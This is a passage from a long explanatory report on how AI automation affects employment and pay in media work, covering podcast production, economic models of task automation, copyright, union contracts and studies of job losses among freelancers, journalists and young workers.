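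Some hosts reduce the risk by collecting email addresses or selling subscriptions directly. This works best for hosts with loyal audiences, who need it least, because longtime fans will sign up for a newsletter but a stranger who liked one clip probably won't.

### Beginners and people behind the microphone

Most of the evidence on loyalty comes from people talking about their favourite podcast, but a new host first has to win listeners over. In the Podcast Study, 45 percent of respondents said that recognising or liking the host could persuade them to try a new show, which helps celebrities and people with an existing following. 55 percent decide whether they like a new podcast within five minutes, and 38 percent are unlikely to give a disappointing one a second chance.

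Beginners now also have to stand out among thousands of automated shows. A listener who has tried three AI podcasts on gardening may not try another gardening podcast, even one made by a gardener. Directories can filter out some of the automated shows. Listen Notes removed more than 63,000 fake AI podcasts in 13 months. But a filter may also remove a genuine newcomer's show if it was recorded on a cheap microphone and its script sounds like a chatbot's.

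New podcasters have some advantages. About a third of podcast consumers started within the past year, up from 28 percent in 2025, so many won't have had time to become attached to a host. AI can also do much of the editing and promotion that beginners could never have afforded. But because every beginner has the same tools, AI makes it easier to start a show, not to get noticed.

Listeners' loyalty gives even less job protection to people they never hear, such as editors. If the host of the example show let AI edit the episodes, most fans would not know, and the surveys suggest that many would not object. An editor might still keep the job because a popular show can afford one and the host values their work, but the job would then depend on the host's loyalty rather than the listeners'.

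## How automating tasks changes the number of jobs and their pay

When software takes over much of the editing, a podcast company can pay for fewer hours, make more episodes or spend the time improving each one. How many people it then employs depends largely on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Pay depends more on which tasks are left for people. Recent economic models suggest that a good interviewer could gain from AI, but their results differ for copywriters. There might be more of them at lower pay, or there might be fewer of them.

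### From 40 hours to 22

Suppose AI shortens four of the steps in the example episode. The savings are invented, like the original hours.

| Step | Hours before | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 6 | 2 |
| Scripting | 4 | 1 |
| Editing and mixing | 12 | 4 |
| Transcript, notes and clips | 4 | 1 |
| Topic and guest, booking, interview, promotion | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 40 | 22 |

The time spent on the tasks in the first four rows falls from 26 hours to 8. The tasks in the last row still take 14 hours, so their share of working time rises from 35 percent to 64 percent.

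These savings are optimistic. If checking an edit takes three hours and the producer redoes every bad one by hand, the software must succeed about 92 percent of the time for editing to average four hours. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models against professionals, the best model matched or beat the professionals in roughly 74 percent of comparisons across all the occupations tested.

A company with five weekly shows used to need 200 hours of work a week, or five full-time producers. It now needs 110 hours, or fewer than three producers. To keep all five busy, it would have to make about nine episodes a week. When the time per episode falls from 40 hours to 22, total hours hold steady only if output rises by 82 percent (40 ÷ 22 ≈ 1.82).

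The company could also keep its staff and make the same five episodes better. Producers might spend the saved time reading more of a guest's work or meeting possible guests. This pays only if better episodes earn enough to cover the wages.

### Would people buy enough?

**Price elasticity of demand** is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total whatever the price, so they buy twice as much when the price halves. When the price falls, they spend more in total if the elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1.

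Suppose the price of an episode follows its labour cost and so falls by 45 percent. If the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price, then:

employment after ÷ employment before = (22 ÷ 40)¹⁻ᵉ

The table applies this to 100 producers who used to make 100 episodes a week.

| Elasticity | Episodes a week | Producers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 135 | 74 |
| 1 | 182 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 245 | 135 |
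| 2 | 331 | 182 |

Employment holds steady at an elasticity of 1 only because the price falls by the same percentage as the labour needed per episode. If wages were half the cost of an episode and other costs stayed the same, the price would fall by 22.5 percent. Demand would then need an elasticity of about 2.3 to keep all 100 producers employed.

Automation may hardly lower the price clients pay. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe what economists call "so-so automation", in which a machine is only slightly better or cheaper than the worker it replaces. If a studio replaces a $300 editor with $280 of software and checking, it removes most of the editor's work but saves only $20, which doesn't give clients a reason to order more.

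For podcasts funded by advertising, limited listening time makes an elasticity far above 1 unlikely. Suppose total listening hours and advertising income per hour stay the same, so the industry's income is fixed. Each episode would cost 45 percent less, so the same income could pay for 82 percent more episodes, which is an elasticity of exactly 1. Each episode would have, on average, 45 percent fewer listeners. Employment would probably be lower than this elasticity implies, since some of the money would go to software companies and show owners. New shows would also have to win listeners in a market where a few hosts have most of the audience.

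Podcast listening time can grow, as it has in the US over the past decade. Most podcasts were free throughout that time, so falling prices can't explain the growth. More listening may create work for producers whether or not AI makes episodes cheaper.

Demand is more likely to be elastic where high prices kept customers from buying more. A museum that could afford an audio guide in only one language might order it in six, and a charity that never made videos might start. Even then, workers benefit only if customers still hire them. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, demand on online freelance markets fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation. Clients may be using more text than before but hiring fewer people to write it because they can use chatbots.

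### When one bad task spoils the whole

An episode with a brilliant interview is worth almost nothing if the sound is unintelligible. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models such work by multiplying the quality levels of its tasks instead of adding them. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, an example the economist Michael Kremer used in the 1990s to illustrate how one weak part can ruin a product.

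Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model's steps:

1. A worker divides a fixed number of hours equally among all the tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets.
2. The firm automates some of the tasks, and software does each of them at a fixed quality.
3. The worker divides the same hours among the tasks that remain and does each of them better.

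With *k* tasks automated and *m* left to the worker, output rises if:

*s*ᵏ × (*a* × *h* ÷ *m*)ᵐ > (*a* × *h* ÷ (*k* + *m*))ᵏ⁺ᵐ

Here *s* is the quality of the software's work, *h* is the worker's hours, and *a* is the quality that an hour of work produces.

Suppose a 40-hour job has eight tasks, five hours on a task produces a quality of 1, and output is the eight qualities multiplied together. The firm automates four tasks, so the worker can spend ten hours instead of five on each of the other four. Their quality doubles to 2, which multiplies output by 2⁴, or 16. The software could then do its four tasks at a quality of only 0.5 without making output worse than before, because 0.5⁴ × 16 = 1. A host could accept a mediocre edit and mediocre notes if the extra time made the interview twice as good.

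Doubling the time spent on a task probably would not double its quality. A host who has already read the guest's book gains little from reading it again. If doubling the time improved each remaining task by only 20 percent, the software would have to reach a quality of about 0.83. The gain from focusing is therefore largest for people who used to rush their most important work, such as a local reporter who files four stories a day and never has time to call a second source.

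When the gain is real, pay can rise even as AI takes over part of the job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a job's tasks depend on each other, exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many people AI will displace. Their model also implies that firms may adopt tools in batches, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the next. For example, a podcast company that buys transcription software then has the text it needs to produce notes and clips automatically.

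By the same reasoning, people with narrow jobs are at greater risk. Imas points out that someone with 20 tasks is still needed after software takes over one of them, while someone with a single task is not. An employer also has more reason to pay for automating the last task in a job, because only then can it stop paying the wage. A narrator who only records company training videos is in this position. So is an audio editor at a large studio where other people do the booking, writing and mixing, but a solo producer who does all of these tasks is not.

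The outlook can also change suddenly. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent. That remaining work may grow to fill the day if demand grows too. But Gans, who discusses the remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, notes that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is a credible option. For example, if interviewing is the only part of a show that AI can't do, the host is in a strong position to negotiate pay, but loses that advantage once the owner has an AI interviewer that listeners accept.

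Some of the change may never appear in pay or employment figures. Gans describes workers who spend the time they save on tasks they enjoy, or who work more intensely because of deadlines and pressure from managers. If a producer saves 18 hours on each episode and spends them on a second show for the same salary, the producer earns much less per episode, but the payroll is unchanged.

### Which tasks are left

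Pay also depends on how many people could do the work that remains. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) assumes that workers must be able to do every task in their job that isn't automated. If software takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and wages fall. If it takes over the easy ones, the job becomes more specialised, so employment falls and wages rise.

Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. This left the accounting clerks with problem-solving and the inventory clerks mostly with counting and stocking.

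| Occupation, 1980 to 2018 | Change in real wages | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, found the same pattern across 303 US occupations. They measured the expertise in a task by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were, then compared the tasks each occupation lost and gained over four decades. They report that wages rose by about 18 percent for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of increase in the expertise a job required.

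The theory's account of employment is less certain. Removing an easy task doesn't disqualify anyone who could already do the hard ones, and the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because each could handle more accounts. The model rules out this explanation by assuming a demand elasticity above 1, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge that saturated demand is a plausible alternative. In media work, where audiences' limited attention limits demand, that alternative deserves at least as much weight as their own explanation.

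The same task can be expert work in one job and a chore in another. Proofreading, in Autor and Thompson's example, is a side task for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant. Software that proofreads saves the professor time but replaces much of the work the assistant was paid to do.

This can affect people in the same occupation differently. If AI makes the rough cut of an interview, a senior producer has more time for the structure of the series, but a junior one loses the task that justified the salary. Autor and Thompson make this argument about software engineers, and add that firms can't all rely on hiring people who gained their experience elsewhere. They expect apprenticeships and similar training to replace the lost entry-level work. Hospitals and airlines run such schemes because they can't operate without qualified staff. A podcast network that needs one editor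 a year has much less reason to pay for training, especially if the editor can leave for a competitor.

### What technical writers would lose

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning to estimate what work AI would leave for people. They trained a model to predict how many years of schooling each task in O\*NET requires, then removed the tasks that people already bring to Claude. Those tasks averaged 14.4 years of schooling, compared with 13.2 for the economy as a whole, so removing them would leave most jobs less skilled.

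Technical writers, who produce manuals and product documentation, are one of their examples.

| Task | Predicted schooling | Seen in Claude use? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing developments in a field to see what needs revising | 18.7 years | Yes |
| Reviewing published material and recommending changes | 16.4 years | Yes |
| Drawing sketches to illustrate material | 13.6 years | No |
| Observing production, development and experiments | 13.5 years | No |

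If these four tasks were the whole job and took equal time, the average schooling required would fall from about 15.6 years to 13.6. Appel and colleagues suggest that the expertise model might then predict lower wages and more employment for technical writers. It would predict higher wages and less employment for real estate managers, because AI covers their record-keeping and leaves them the negotiations.

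Schooling is a poor measure of some skills, however. Appel and colleagues point out that wiring a circuit breaker takes little formal education but a lot of expertise. The same may be true of observing experiments, which is the least skilled task in the table when measured by schooling. A technical writer who watches engineers at work and notices that they skip a step in the official procedure has learned something that no published document contains. This task resembles reporting, which is hard to automate.

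The calculation also removes a task completely as soon as it appears often enough in Claude's data. But Claude succeeded in about 66 percent of college-level conversations, so somebody still had to recognise the failures. A technical writer who checks AI's revisions needs nearly as much knowledge as one who writes them, which would limit the fall in pay as long as employers insist on proper checks.

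### Spread across the job or concentrated in a few tasks

A third approach looks at how evenly AI affects a job. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, calculate two quantities:

average exposure: *m* = Σ (*w* × *x*)

concentration: *c* = Σ (*w* × (*x* − *m*)²)

Here *x* is how much AI improves the technology for a task, *w* is the task's weight in the job, and the weights add up to 1. A higher weighted average of *x* reduces demand for the occupation, but demand rises when the improvements are concentrated in fewer tasks, because workers can move their time to tasks AI hasn't affected.

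For the podcast, let *x* be the share of time saved on each step and *w* the step's share of the original 40 hours. Average exposure is then 0.45 and concentration is 0.11. If AI had instead cut the time for every step by 45 percent, including the interview, average exposure would be the same but concentration would be zero. The producer would have no task unaffected by AI to move to, so the model predicts a larger fall in demand for producers.

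Hampole and colleagues tested this with job postings and résumés, which show what firms used AI for and whom they employed. Firms that adopt AI may have been growing anyway, so the researchers relied on differences in where firms had traditionally recruited. Firms whose usual universities later produced many AI graduates could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons unrelated to their recent success.

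An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. The same increase in concentration raised that share by about 7.5 percent. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which roughly offset the losses in highly paid, exposed jobs overall. A media company whose audience or advertising is shrinking can't count on that growth.

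The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover older uses of AI such as fraud detection and sales forecasts. But Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, found a similar pattern when they compared patents with occupations' tasks as far back as the nineteenth century. Broad exposure usually reduced employment, but the loss was smaller when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks.

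They also found no consistent link between employment and new technology for interpersonal tasks, and suggest that social skills may offer some protection. This may be a weak guide for hosts and reporters, because occupations built on dealing with people had little exposure to new technology throughout the period. There are therefore few past cases comparable to an AI that conducts interviews.

### An editor, a host and a copywriter

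The table applies each model to three media jobs. The predictions depend on which tasks a person does, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Job | O-ring model | Expertise model | Concentration model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast editor: AI cleans up the sound, the editor shapes the story | Better episodes, possibly higher pay | Higher pay, fewer editors | Small loss or a gain |
| Interview host: AI does research and notes | A better interview, possibly higher pay | Higher pay if interviewing is the scarce skill | Small loss or a gain |
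| Copywriter: AI drafts and revises nearly everything | The job may disappear if writing is all it contains | Lower pay, more people doing the work | Fewer jobs |

The predictions for the editor change if AI can also shape the story. The expertise model would predict lower pay and more people able to produce a decent episode. The concentration model would predict fewer editing jobs, because AI would affect nearly every task in the job. One software improvement could therefore move an editor from the first row to something like the third.

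The models make different predictions for the host only if research was the hard part of the job. On a science show, a presenter with a pleasant voice and an AI briefing might be good enough to replace a host with a doctorate, which would lower the pay. A better briefing does not let more people compete for the job if the audience follows the show for the host's personality.

The disagreement over copywriters is the most important, because it concerns whether they lose pay, work or both. Liu and colleagues explain that the expertise model is about the supply of qualified workers, while their own is about employers' demand for them. Supply and demand can change at once. If AI lets any marketing assistant produce acceptable copy, the pay for copy falls, and whether employment rises depends again on how much more copy companies want. Many of the newcomers would keep their old job titles, so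 official figures could show fewer copywriters even if more people were writing copy for a living, at least for part of the week.

### Copyright and human authorship

A company may keep people in creative work because it needs to own the result. US copyright protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that a picture could not be registered with a machine as its sole author. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that writing prompts is generally not enough to make someone the author of what AI produces. A person can still own what they wrote in a work made partly with AI, and their creative selection or arrangement of AI material.

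A studio that hopes to sell sequels and merchandise has a strong reason to hire a writer, because competitors might be free to copy a script written entirely by AI. But copyright's human authorship requirement sets no minimum number of people or hours. One writer who substantially revises ten AI drafts gives the studio some copyright protection for each, even if ten writers used to do the work. That protection would cover the writer's contribution but not the parts the AI generated.

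Copyright matters much less where nobody expects to resell the work. A shop owner doesn't mind much if a rival copies the description of a kettle, and a daily news podcast is worthless within a week. Copyright also does little for the editor of an interview show, because the host's questions and script are human work whether a person or AI removes the background noise.

### Writers' and actors' contracts

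Union contracts limit replacement more directly. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the major US film and television studios, AI cannot be credited as a writer. A studio may give a writer an AI draft, but it must disclose that the draft came from AI and can't use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. It also can't require a writer to use AI. The agreement separately set a minimum number of writers for most series that use a writers' room, from three for short seasons to six for long ones. This minimum may protect more jobs than the AI terms do because studios must hire that many writers, although it doesn't oblige them to order any series.

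The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won different protections that year. A studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica and has to pay for its use. The contract does not ban wholly synthetic performers, but a studio that wants to use one in place of a human must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

The writers' agreement ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June 2026, so productions since then are covered by whatever terms followed. Film and television editors have a separate agreement, negotiated by the stage and screen workers' union IATSE, that runs until the end of July 2027. Employers can't make these editors write AI prompts if doing so would displace a colleague covered by the agreement.

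These terms bind only companies that have signed them. The writers' and actors' unions also have separate contracts for some podcasts and newsrooms, with terms that vary by employer. Independent podcast producers who haven't signed a union contract can clone a voice or generate a script, subject to the law and their other contracts. Freelance copywriters are in the weakest position. They usually have no collective agreement, and agreeing among themselves on a minimum price may break US competition law, which treats them as separate businesses.

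## What has happened to media employment since 2022

Some of the clearest evidence of losses to AI among media workers is for freelance copywriters, who also have the least protection from contracts. Film, broadcasting and publishing have lost far more jobs since 2022, but AI is only one of several plausible causes, and in film it is probably not the main one. Studies of employees have found little effect on pay or unemployment so far, although companies seem to be hiring fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI. A few publishers have named AI as a reason for cutting staff, usually along with falling circulation.

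### Three counts of lost jobs

The economics writer Joseph Politano (2026) reports in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that US creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years. More than 100,000 of those jobs were in film, television and sound recording, which lost nearly a third of their workforce, and more than 70,000 were in written publishing. Media employment had previously fallen this fast for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Politano thinks AI's share of the losses is very hard to prove but sees signs of its influence.

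Otis College found that creative employment in California fell from 848,000 in late 2022 to about 734,000 in 2025, and concluded that AI is not responsible. *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) provides a third count and makes no claim about the cause.

| Count | Industries | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
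| Politano | US media, film and digital arts | Four years to 2026 | More than 200,000 jobs lost |
| Otis College | California's creative economy, including new media, fashion and architecture | Late 2022 to 2025 | 114,000 jobs lost, about 13% |
| Palmedo and colleagues | US film, sound, publishing and broadcasting | Late 2022 to late 2024 | −6.0%, against +3.9% in other industries |

The California and national counts use different definitions of creative work, so subtracting California's losses from the national total would not give the losses in the other states. Palmedo and colleagues' publishing category includes software companies, which may be why the decline they report is so much smaller than the one Politano reports for film.

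### Screens and stages

Politano's main argument for AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. AI would produce this pattern because a video generator can compete with an animation studio but not with live theatre. But Politano also lists consolidation in Hollywood, offshoring and the rise of social media creators as possible causes, and these would produce much the same pattern. Studios can film a series in Hungary instead of Los Angeles, but promoters can't offshore a concert for a Denver audience. When viewers switch from television to YouTube, broadcasters lose money but theatres keep their audiences.

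The shift towards live events also began before generative AI. Politano describes how file-sharing and then streaming lowered what people paid for recorded music, which made musicians depend more on tours. Some of the recent growth in live entertainment may be a recovery from venue closures during the pandemic.

The timing of job losses in film suggests that AI was not the main cause. The writers' and actors' strikes stopped much of Hollywood's production for months in 2023, when video generators could make only short, unreliable clips. Studios also cut their budgets after spending more on streaming shows than subscribers brought in. Otis College reports that studios are making far less, whereas if AI were replacing film crews, they would be making a similar number of shows with fewer people.

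AI could still contribute to job losses by drawing viewers away. Politano notes that films and television are losing viewing time to videos from ordinary users, more and more of which involve AI. A camera operator could lose work this way even if software can't operate a camera on a film set.

The losses have stayed near 50,000 a year, even though AI could do little film work in 2022 and can do much more in 2026. If AI were causing the losses, they should have started small and grown. Politano sees them accelerating in recent months, which might be the start of such a pattern, but a few months of data can't establish it.

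The evidence that AI has reduced employment looks stronger in graphic design than in newspapers and magazines. Newspapers and magazines were losing jobs for decades before ChatGPT, so part of their recent decline would probably have happened anyway. Design employment had been fairly stable until its recent downturn, and image generators can do some of designers' work. But designers also depend on advertising budgets, so the downturn alone doesn't show how many of them AI replaced.

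### Does California's decline clear AI?

Otis College's first argument uses a method called shift-share analysis, which divides a change in employment into three parts:

change = *e* × *n* + *e* × (*i* − *n*) + *e* × (*c* − *i*)

Here *e* is the number of jobs an industry had in California at the start, *n* is the growth rate of all US employment, *i* is the industry's growth rate nationwide, and *c* is its growth rate in California. The three parts are the national effect, the industry effect and the regional effect.

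Suppose an industry had 1,000 jobs in California, and total US employment then grew by 4 percent while the industry shrank by 10 percent nationally and 25 percent in California. The national effect is +40 jobs, the industry effect is −140 and the regional effect is −150, for a total loss of 250 jobs.

Otis College attributes 57,000 of the 114,000 lost jobs to conditions specific to California, such as high housing costs, and the other half to trends in the industries. The calculation doesn't identify why jobs disappeared, because an industry effect can have any cause that operates nationwide, including AI. If AI had caused the whole 10 percent decline in the example, its effect would be included in the −140.

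AI could also have caused some of the regional effect if Californian companies adopted it sooner than others. Otis College tested this by checking whether California fell furthest behind the rest of the country in the industries most exposed to AI. It found that California had fallen furthest behind in the least exposed industries. This is reasonable evidence that AI does not explain California's extra losses, but the test cannot show whether AI caused losses that California shares with other states.

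The regional figure of 57,000 is hard to reconcile with the losses reported by sector. Otis College divides the creative economy into nine sectors and lists the four with the largest California-specific losses: 4,500 each in creative goods and among independent artists and managers, 4,100 in fashion, and 4,000 in new media. Even if the other five had lost 4,000 each, the total would be only about 37,000.

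Film is not among those four. Employment in film, television and sound fell by 29.6 percent in California. That is close to the national decline, which Politano puts at nearly a third over a slightly later period. The two figures partly measure the same losses, because California has so many of the country's film jobs. Still, their similarity suggests that the state's high costs explain little of the decline. The remaining possible explanations are the streaming bust, production abroad, competition from online creators and AI.

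### Why exposed occupations can grow while media shrinks

Otis College also argues that employment in the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI has grown faster than in the rest of the economy, whichever of three measures of exposure is used. Writers, artists and software developers gained jobs after ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers, whose work is much less exposed, lost them. If AI were destroying creative jobs on a large scale, one would expect the more exposed occupations to have done worse.

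But the exposed group mixes very different kinds of work. There are far more software developers than writers, so growth in software could hide a decline in writing or illustration. Otis College says writers and artists gained jobs too, but a group average can't show how many.

The occupations also depend on different industries. Actors lose work when studios make fewer films and shows, whatever AI can do, while writers can also work for a bank, a hospital or a software company. A fairer test would compare occupations within the same kind of media company, such as copywriters and camera operators at advertising agencies. Neither Politano nor Otis College makes that comparison.

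The two sets of figures also count different people. Otis College's industry totals come from unemployment insurance records, which cover employees, while its occupational trends come from the Current Population Survey, which also includes the self-employed. If a magazine dismisses a staff writer who then freelances for half the income, the magazine industry loses a job but the number of writers stays the same. The number of writers can therefore grow even as many secure, well-paid writing jobs disappear.

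Otis College has good reason to reject the idea that AI caused most of California's job losses. But these comparisons can't support its stronger conclusion that AI "isn't responsible".

### Employers that want AI skills

Palmedo and colleagues find that employment in film, publishing and broadcasting moved in parallel with employment in other industries until late 2022, then fell behind by a statistically significant amount. The timing matches ChatGPT's release, but it also matches the strikes and the cuts in streaming budgets.

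They then compared employment in US metropolitan areas with the number of local job advertisements that required AI skills. In places and periods with more such advertisements, media companies tended to employ more people with a university degree, although this link weakened after 2022. For workers aged 22 to 24, the link was negative and became more negative after generative AI arrived. The link was close to zero for women and positive for men, though for men it weakened after 2022.

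These differences are a poor guide to what media employers want, because the data on job advertisements cover the whole information sector, which includes telecommunications and data companies as well as media. A cluster of AI advertisements in Seattle may come from a cloud computing firm hiring engineers and have little to do with a local newspaper's decisions about reporters.

### The evidence from freelancers

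Online marketplaces provide better evidence because clients there can stop ordering work overnight, and the platform records every job. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, compared Upwork freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected, such as writing and editing, with freelancers in less affected ones. The method, called difference-in-differences, works as follows:

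effect = (change for affected freelancers) − (change for the others)

For example, if jobs for writers fell by 5 percent while jobs for the comparison group fell by 3 percent, the estimated effect would be −2 percentage points. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a weak economy.

After ChatGPT's release, the affected freelancers got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less than they otherwise would have. Image generators reduced designers' and illustrators' jobs by about 4 percent and their earnings by about 9 percent. Freelancers with excellent records suffered at least as much as the rest, perhaps because clients could get acceptable work from software.

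In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied job postings instead of freelancers' incomes and found much larger effects. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing fell by about 30 percent relative to postings for work that was harder to automate. After image generators became available, postings for image creation fell by 17 percent. The comparison group included audio and video services, which fits Chin and colleagues' finding that demand for video work grew on Upwork while demand for writing fell.

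The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A copywriter who loses clients may find other work on the platform, which limits the fall in their income but not the fall in writing jobs. A study of existing freelancers also misses people who would have joined the platform as writers but never did, although a count of postings still reflects the lost work.

Demirci and colleagues found that the writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and paid more. But average pay rises when clients stop paying people for the easy jobs, even if skilled writers earn no more than before. In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for skills AI can replace fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks. A company may still want a person to write its annual report while using a chatbot for a batch of product descriptions.

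These studies are the strongest evidence that AI has taken paid work from people in the media. They cover only online marketplaces, where clients tend to buy small, well-defined jobs from strangers, so the percentages probably overstate the effect on staff writers. Most of the data come from the first year or two after ChatGPT's release. Today's models are much better, so the effect on freelancers could now be larger.

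Results for artists in general are less clear. Palmedo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Makridis that found no overall fall in artists' earnings, but a fall in employment among those whose work was most exposed to AI. An average for all artists would combine illustrators who compete with image generators and sculptors who don't.

### Journalists in Denmark

Employees have so far fared better than freelancers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalists and marketing professionals. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared how both changed for chatbot users and non-users, and for workplaces that did and did not encourage chatbots.

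The study found no significant effect of AI on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The data ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent, although the estimate for journalists alone is less certain because it rests on fewer people. Users each saved about 3 percent of their working time, or roughly one hour in a 37-hour week, which an employer can't easily turn into job cuts.

The design would miss some of the ways journalists can lose jobs to AI. If readers get their news from a chatbot, a newspaper that bans AI in its newsroom loses traffic just like one that encourages it. Comparing the two would then show no effect, even if both had to lay off reporters. The surveys also took place in late 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

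Denmark may also differ from countries where employers can dismiss people more cheaply. In either case, a company that wants fewer writers can wait for some to leave and not replace them. Job seekers would notice first, and they don't appear in a comparison of existing employees.

### Young people who don't get hired

The best-known evidence on new workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, a payroll processor for US employers. From late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 6 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew among older workers in the same occupations. After the researchers adjusted for changes that affected whole companies, the decline relative to less exposed jobs was about 16 percent.

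Adjusting for company-wide changes matters because many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. A company that had a bad year would be expected to hire fewer young people for all kinds of work. The decline was also larger where people mostly use AI to automate tasks than where they use it for assistance. But companies that need to save money may stop hiring junior programmers before junior sales staff for reasons unrelated to AI, and adjusting for company-wide changes can't remove that difference.

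Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used a different source, the Current Population Survey, to compare the quarter of US workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent who had none. Unemployment trends had been similar in both groups since ChatGPT's release. Their method could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so it should have picked up a major wave of layoffs in exposed jobs.

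But unemployment is a limited measure for creative workers. The survey counts a copywriter who has lost half their clients as employed. It also counts someone as outside the labour force, not unemployed, if they give up looking for work and return to university.

Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also looked at hiring. In 2024, people aged 22 to 25 became less likely to start jobs in highly exposed occupations, while the rate at which they started jobs in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2 percent a month. The rate for exposed occupations has averaged 14 percent lower since ChatGPT's release than in 2022. Workers over 25 saw no such fall.

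The result is only just statistically significant, and survey respondents sometimes misreport job changes. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or taken different ones. But the payroll data show a similar pattern, which makes a coincidence less likely.

Neither study isolates the media. Programmers and customer service staff are among the most exposed workers, so a fall in their hiring could produce the overall result even if publishers were hiring as many trainees as before. Palmedo and colleagues' results for workers aged 22 to 24 come from media industries, but they have the problems with job advertisements described above. AI has therefore probably reduced junior hiring somewhere in the economy, and it is plausible but unproven that it has done so in the media.

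### What the industry loses with its junior jobs

One video editor told Otis College, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore", and said they hear about the great tools available instead. Otis College found that tools were not yet replacing assistants at scale, but several interviewees worried about where new talent would come from.

Software can now do the dull job of logging 30 hours of footage. But an assistant editor who logs it also finds out which three minutes the senior editor chose, and can ask why. If software does the logging, the studio saves the assistant's wages, but nobody learns from the senior editor's choice. Similarly, a trainee reporter who spends evenings at council meetings gradually learns which councillors will return a call, and loses that chance if software covers the meetings instead.

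The damage could take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior editors who each stay for 20 years, so 50 leave every year. If one assistant in four becomes a senior editor after five years, studios together need to hire 200 assistants a year to replace them. If AI leads studios to hire only 100, the number of senior editors stays at 1,000 for the first five years, because people hired earlier are still moving up. After that, only 25 assistants a year become senior editors while 50 senior editors leave, so the total falls to 750 over the next ten years.

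That would be a shortage only if the industry still needed 1,000 senior editors. If AI allowed 750 to do the same work, the smaller intake would be about right. Studios have to decide now how many assistants to hire, without knowing what AI will be able to do in 15 years. Hiring too few is harder to correct than hiring too many, because nobody can train an experienced editor in a few months.

Beginners can learn some skills without an employer. Someone with a laptop can edit a podcast, publish it and see where people stop listening. They are less likely to learn what they missed, because audience figures don't show that a guest dodged the most important question.

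### How many media companies use AI

Media companies use AI more than most businesses. In a US Census Bureau survey cited by Otis College, about 20 percent of all companies in late 2025 said they had used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks, compared with 46 percent in publishing, 43 percent in film and sound recording, and 41 percent in broadcasting. By December 2026, the overall share had reached a quarter, and the share among computing and publishing firms had passed 60 percent, according to *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

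These percentages measure how many companies use AI at all, not how much of their work it does. A publisher that uses a chatbot to draft invoices counts the same as one that uses it to write the news. Several production studios told Otis College that they used AI mainly for email, billing and dealing with suppliers. One interviewee's games studio had banned it because fans objected. The survey's publishing category may also include software companies, which would raise the figure for publishing.

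*Umfrage von Correctiv und journalist* (2026), a survey of individuals, reports a higher figure, with about 80 percent of nearly 130 German media workers using AI regularly. People who are interested in AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the share in all German newsrooms could be lower.

Some companies want AI to do most of a newsroom's work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* describes a company whose software lets one person run a local news site, with AI handling the writing, publishing and marketing. Such a site might create a job in a town that has lost its newspaper, but elsewhere it could compete with a newspaper that still employs several reporters.

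### Newsroom cuts that employers do not blame on AI

The trade publication Press Gazette counted about 6,000 announced cuts to journalism jobs in the UK and US in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked*). The annual number fell by more than 40 percent between 2023 and 2025 while AI use in newsrooms was spreading, so AI is unlikely to have caused most of the cuts in those years, although newsrooms that have already dismissed many people also have fewer left to dismiss.

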